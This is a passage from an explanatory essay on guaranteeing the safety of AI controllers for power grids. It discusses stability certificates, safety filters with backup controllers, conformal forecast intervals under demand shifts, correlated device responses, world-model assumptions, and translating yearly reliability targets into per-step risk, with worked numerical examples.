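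All these proofs concern a steady state. They do not show whether the grid can move safely from one state to the next, and the Spanish blackout of April 2025 unfolded within seconds. *Closing the Loop* (2022) reports that a model of the dynamics of a planned North Sea wind hub was too complex for worst-case guarantees. Ammann writes that it may not be tractable to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She favours certificates, which are mathematical functions that an AI finds by a long search and a simple program can check. One kind assigns an "energy" to each state of the grid, and if the controller always lowers that energy, the grid must settle down.

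### A learned controller with a safety filter

A second approach checks each of the learned controller's actions before it takes effect, instead of proving the controller itself safe. In a version Dalrymple describes, an action is allowed only if a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterward. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the check at the previous step has already shown that it can recover.

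Suppose a battery stores up to 400 MWh and can deliver 100 MW. If a line fails, it must supply a town with 50 MW for two hours until a generator starts, so it needs to keep 100 MWh. A learned controller trades the rest and proposes a new output every quarter of an hour. The filter allows the action only if

charge now − output × ¼ hour ≥ 100 MWh.

With 110 MWh in the battery, the controller proposes discharging at the full 100 MW. That would leave 85 MWh, so the filter reduces the output to 40 MW, which leaves exactly 100 MWh. By induction, the battery always has enough, however badly the controller has learned, because it starts with at least 100 MWh and no permitted action takes it below that.

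It also depends on the town needing no more than 50 MW. If a freeze raises its load to 75 MW, the battery lasts 80 minutes and the town loses power 40 minutes before the generator is ready, even though the filter has worked correctly. A monitor that compared the town's actual load with the assumed 50 MW could detect the change before a line failed and raise the minimum charge to 150 MWh. The battery would then need half an hour at full power to add the extra energy, and could do so only if the grid had spare power.

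A filter and a controller can also fail together. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that two independent safeguards that each fail once in *n* cases fail together once in *n*² cases. With *n* = 100, that is once in 10,000. But if both read the battery's charge from the same faulty sensor, they fail together once in 100, just as power plants do when their failures share a cause.

Dalrymple reports no grid trial of such a filter. Its performance under unusual demand depends mainly on how much the engineers leave in reserve, which they cannot work out from the induction.

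### Conformal intervals when demand shifts

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee about a forecast rather than an action, and it works with any forecasting model. Suppose a forecaster has 99 past errors and wants a range that contains the actual load nine times out of ten. They sort the errors by size and take the 90th smallest, say 2,000 MW. If the forecast is 70,000 MW, the range runs from 68,000 to 72,000 MW.

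If the next error comes from the same process as the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it takes one of the first 90 is therefore 90 percent.

The proof needs no bell curve and no knowledge of the model, only that the new day resembles the old ones. The 2020 lockdown broke that condition. The average error of the French model that Obst and colleagues tested rose from 1.39 to 4.83 percent. If the earlier errors were normally distributed, a 90 percent range would have extended about 2.9 percent either side of the forecast. How many lockdown loads would have fallen inside depends on the shape of the new errors:

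- about 36 percent, if the errors simply grew in both directions
- about 13 percent, if every forecast became too high by the same amount and the scatter stayed the same.

The lockdown forecasts were mostly too high, so the true figure was probably nearer the second.

Forecasters can adjust the range as they go. Suppose they widen it by 450 MW on each side after a miss and narrow it by 50 MW after a hit. Nine hits then cancel one miss. Over any number of days,

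change in margin = 500 MW × (misses − 0.1 × days).

If the margin never moves more than 5,000 MW from its starting value, the share of misses over a year must be within 2.7 percentage points of 10 percent. This holds for any sequence of loads, even one chosen by an adversary.

But as with any calibration over a whole year, a forecaster can meet this guarantee even if its ranges fail throughout a cold spell. If a freeze raises the forecast error to 5,000 MW, a margin of 2,000 MW that widens after each miss will take seven misses to reach that level. With one update a day, a four-day freeze ends before the margin is wide enough, so the load falls outside the range on all four days.

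### When control changes demand

External events such as lockdowns and freezes shift electricity demand, and a controller's own actions can too. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar problem with self-driving cars. A million safe test miles may be little evidence of future safety if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to the cars.

A group of 500,000 air conditioners that each draw 3 kW and run 40 percent of the time on a hot afternoon uses 600 MW on average. If they switch on and off independently, the total varies by only about 1 MW. If a controller turns them all off for half an hour to relieve the grid, the homes warm up, and nearly every air conditioner starts at once when the signal ends. Their load jumps to about 1,500 MW, 900 MW above its usual level, because the controller has synchronized units that had been switching independently. Bringing the homes back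 in ten groups would limit each jump to 150 MW.

The data centres that disconnected from Virginia's grid together in July 2026 did so without an AI coordinating them. An AI that sends every device the same signal would make their behaviour even more correlated.

Batteries that answer the same price can overcorrect. Suppose a grid is short by some amount, and the batteries together raise their output by *k* megawatts for every megawatt of the shortage. Five minutes later, the imbalance is

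new imbalance = (1 − *k*) × old imbalance.

| Response *k* | Start | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 MW short | 500 short | 250 short | 125 short |
| 1.5 | 1,000 MW short | 500 surplus | 250 short | 125 surplus |
| 2.5 | 1,000 MW short | 1,500 surplus | 2,250 short | 3,375 surplus |

The imbalance shrinks as long as the combined response, *k*, is below 2. If 100,000 batteries have a *k* of 0.5, then 500,000 identical ones have a *k* of 2.5. An engineer could prove that the battery's software works well in the first fleet, but the same software would destabilise the grid once enough people bought the battery.

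Control can bias the training data too. Suppose load on a hot afternoon would be 80,000 MW, and a controller always cuts it to 78,000. The meters record 78,000, so a model retrained on their data forecasts 78,000. If the controller then makes no cut because of that forecast, load will be 2,000 MW above the forecast. Forecasters can avoid this by adding the cuts back to the recorded load, as ERCOT did for Uri, but then they need to estimate how much power customers would have used without the cuts.

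### Whether anyone can model people and weather

All these guarantees need a world model, but nobody can write exact equations for what ten million customers will do in a freeze. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours, without assigning a probability to each. The verifier must then show that the AI is safe for every behaviour in the set. Venzke and colleagues' range of 60 to 100 percent is an example of such a set.

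The difficulty is then in choosing the set. If a million electric cars can each charge at 7 kW, the safest assumption is that they may all charge at once and draw 7,000 MW, but always holding that much in reserve would be very expensive. Assuming that at most a fifth charge together lowers the figure to 1,400 MW. Only data about drivers can support that assumption, and a hurricane warning could lead everyone to charge on the same evening.

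Dalrymple and colleagues also consider the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. One reply is that a model should include its own uncertainty, so that a more uncertain model gives a weaker guarantee. This works only for uncertainty the modellers recognise. Before Winter Storm Uri, ERCOT's consultants left the link between cold and breakdowns out of their study, and the spread of the model's results could not have revealed the gap.

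Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would itself need an accurate model of the world, so such a model must be possible. That may answer fears about a scheming superintelligence, but it does little to address risks to grids, because a device can endanger a grid without a model of the world. The equipment that disconnected data centres in Virginia in 2024 only counted voltage dips.

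Their third and best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. For example, ERCOT's consultants admitted their omission in a footnote, which gave any reader grounds to challenge the result. But some safeguards need much weaker assumptions than others. A relay that disconnects customers at 59.3 Hz responds to the measured frequency and needs no forecast of the weather or of anyone's behaviour. It can still fail to prevent a blackout, as happened in Spain. Engineers can therefore model less by acting on measurements where possible and reserving the hard modelling for decisions they must make in advance, such as how much charge to keep for the evening.

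### From a yearly target to a decision every four seconds

Planners limit shortages to 0.1 days a year, while a controller may act every few seconds. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that connects the two time scales. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model stays safe for *n* steps in reality with a probability of at least

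(1 − ε)*ⁿ*.

A controller that acts every four seconds takes 7.9 million steps a year. If the model is wrong once in a million steps, the formula guarantees a safe year with a probability of only 0.04 percent. Raising that to 90 percent would require an error rate below one in 75 million steps. No test could confirm that error rate for a freeze that comes once in ten years.

The formula gives a minimum, and the real odds may be much better, because an error in the model does not always lead to an unsafe action and because errors, like shortages, cluster. If one step in a million is wrong but the errors come in hour-long spells, there is less than one spell per century on average, and about 99 percent of years have none. The average error rate is the same whether or not errors cluster, so it is a poor guide to the risk in any one year.

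Nearly all the risk falls on a few cold mornings and hot evenings, so dividing the yearly limit evenly among the steps would be a mistake. A controller that used the average would take too many precautions in April and too few in a freeze. The controller needs an estimate of the risk over the next few hours, given the current weather, breakdowns and battery charge.

The value of lost load is easier to apply to a controller. Texas sets it at $35,000 per MWh. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the grid will run short in the next hour, keeping a megawatt-hour in a battery for that hour is worth $35, and the controller should sell it now if the price is $100. If the chance is 1 in 10, the same energy is worth $3,500 and the controller should keep it. The weak point is the estimated probability of a shortage, which comes from a model of the weather and the power plants.

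The security rules that operators already follow are a better starting point for guarantees about an AI system's individual actions than the yearly reliability target. Before each action, a filter can check that the grid would survive the loss of a large plant or line, if the power-flow calculation is fast enough.

Designers can still use the yearly target to work out how often the controller will face a shortage it cannot prevent. In the data-centre example, shortages average 24 minutes a year, or 360 of the controller's 7.9 million steps. Training data from ordinary operation will contain almost no shortages, so designers have to simulate them and specify which customers the controller may cut off, and for how long.
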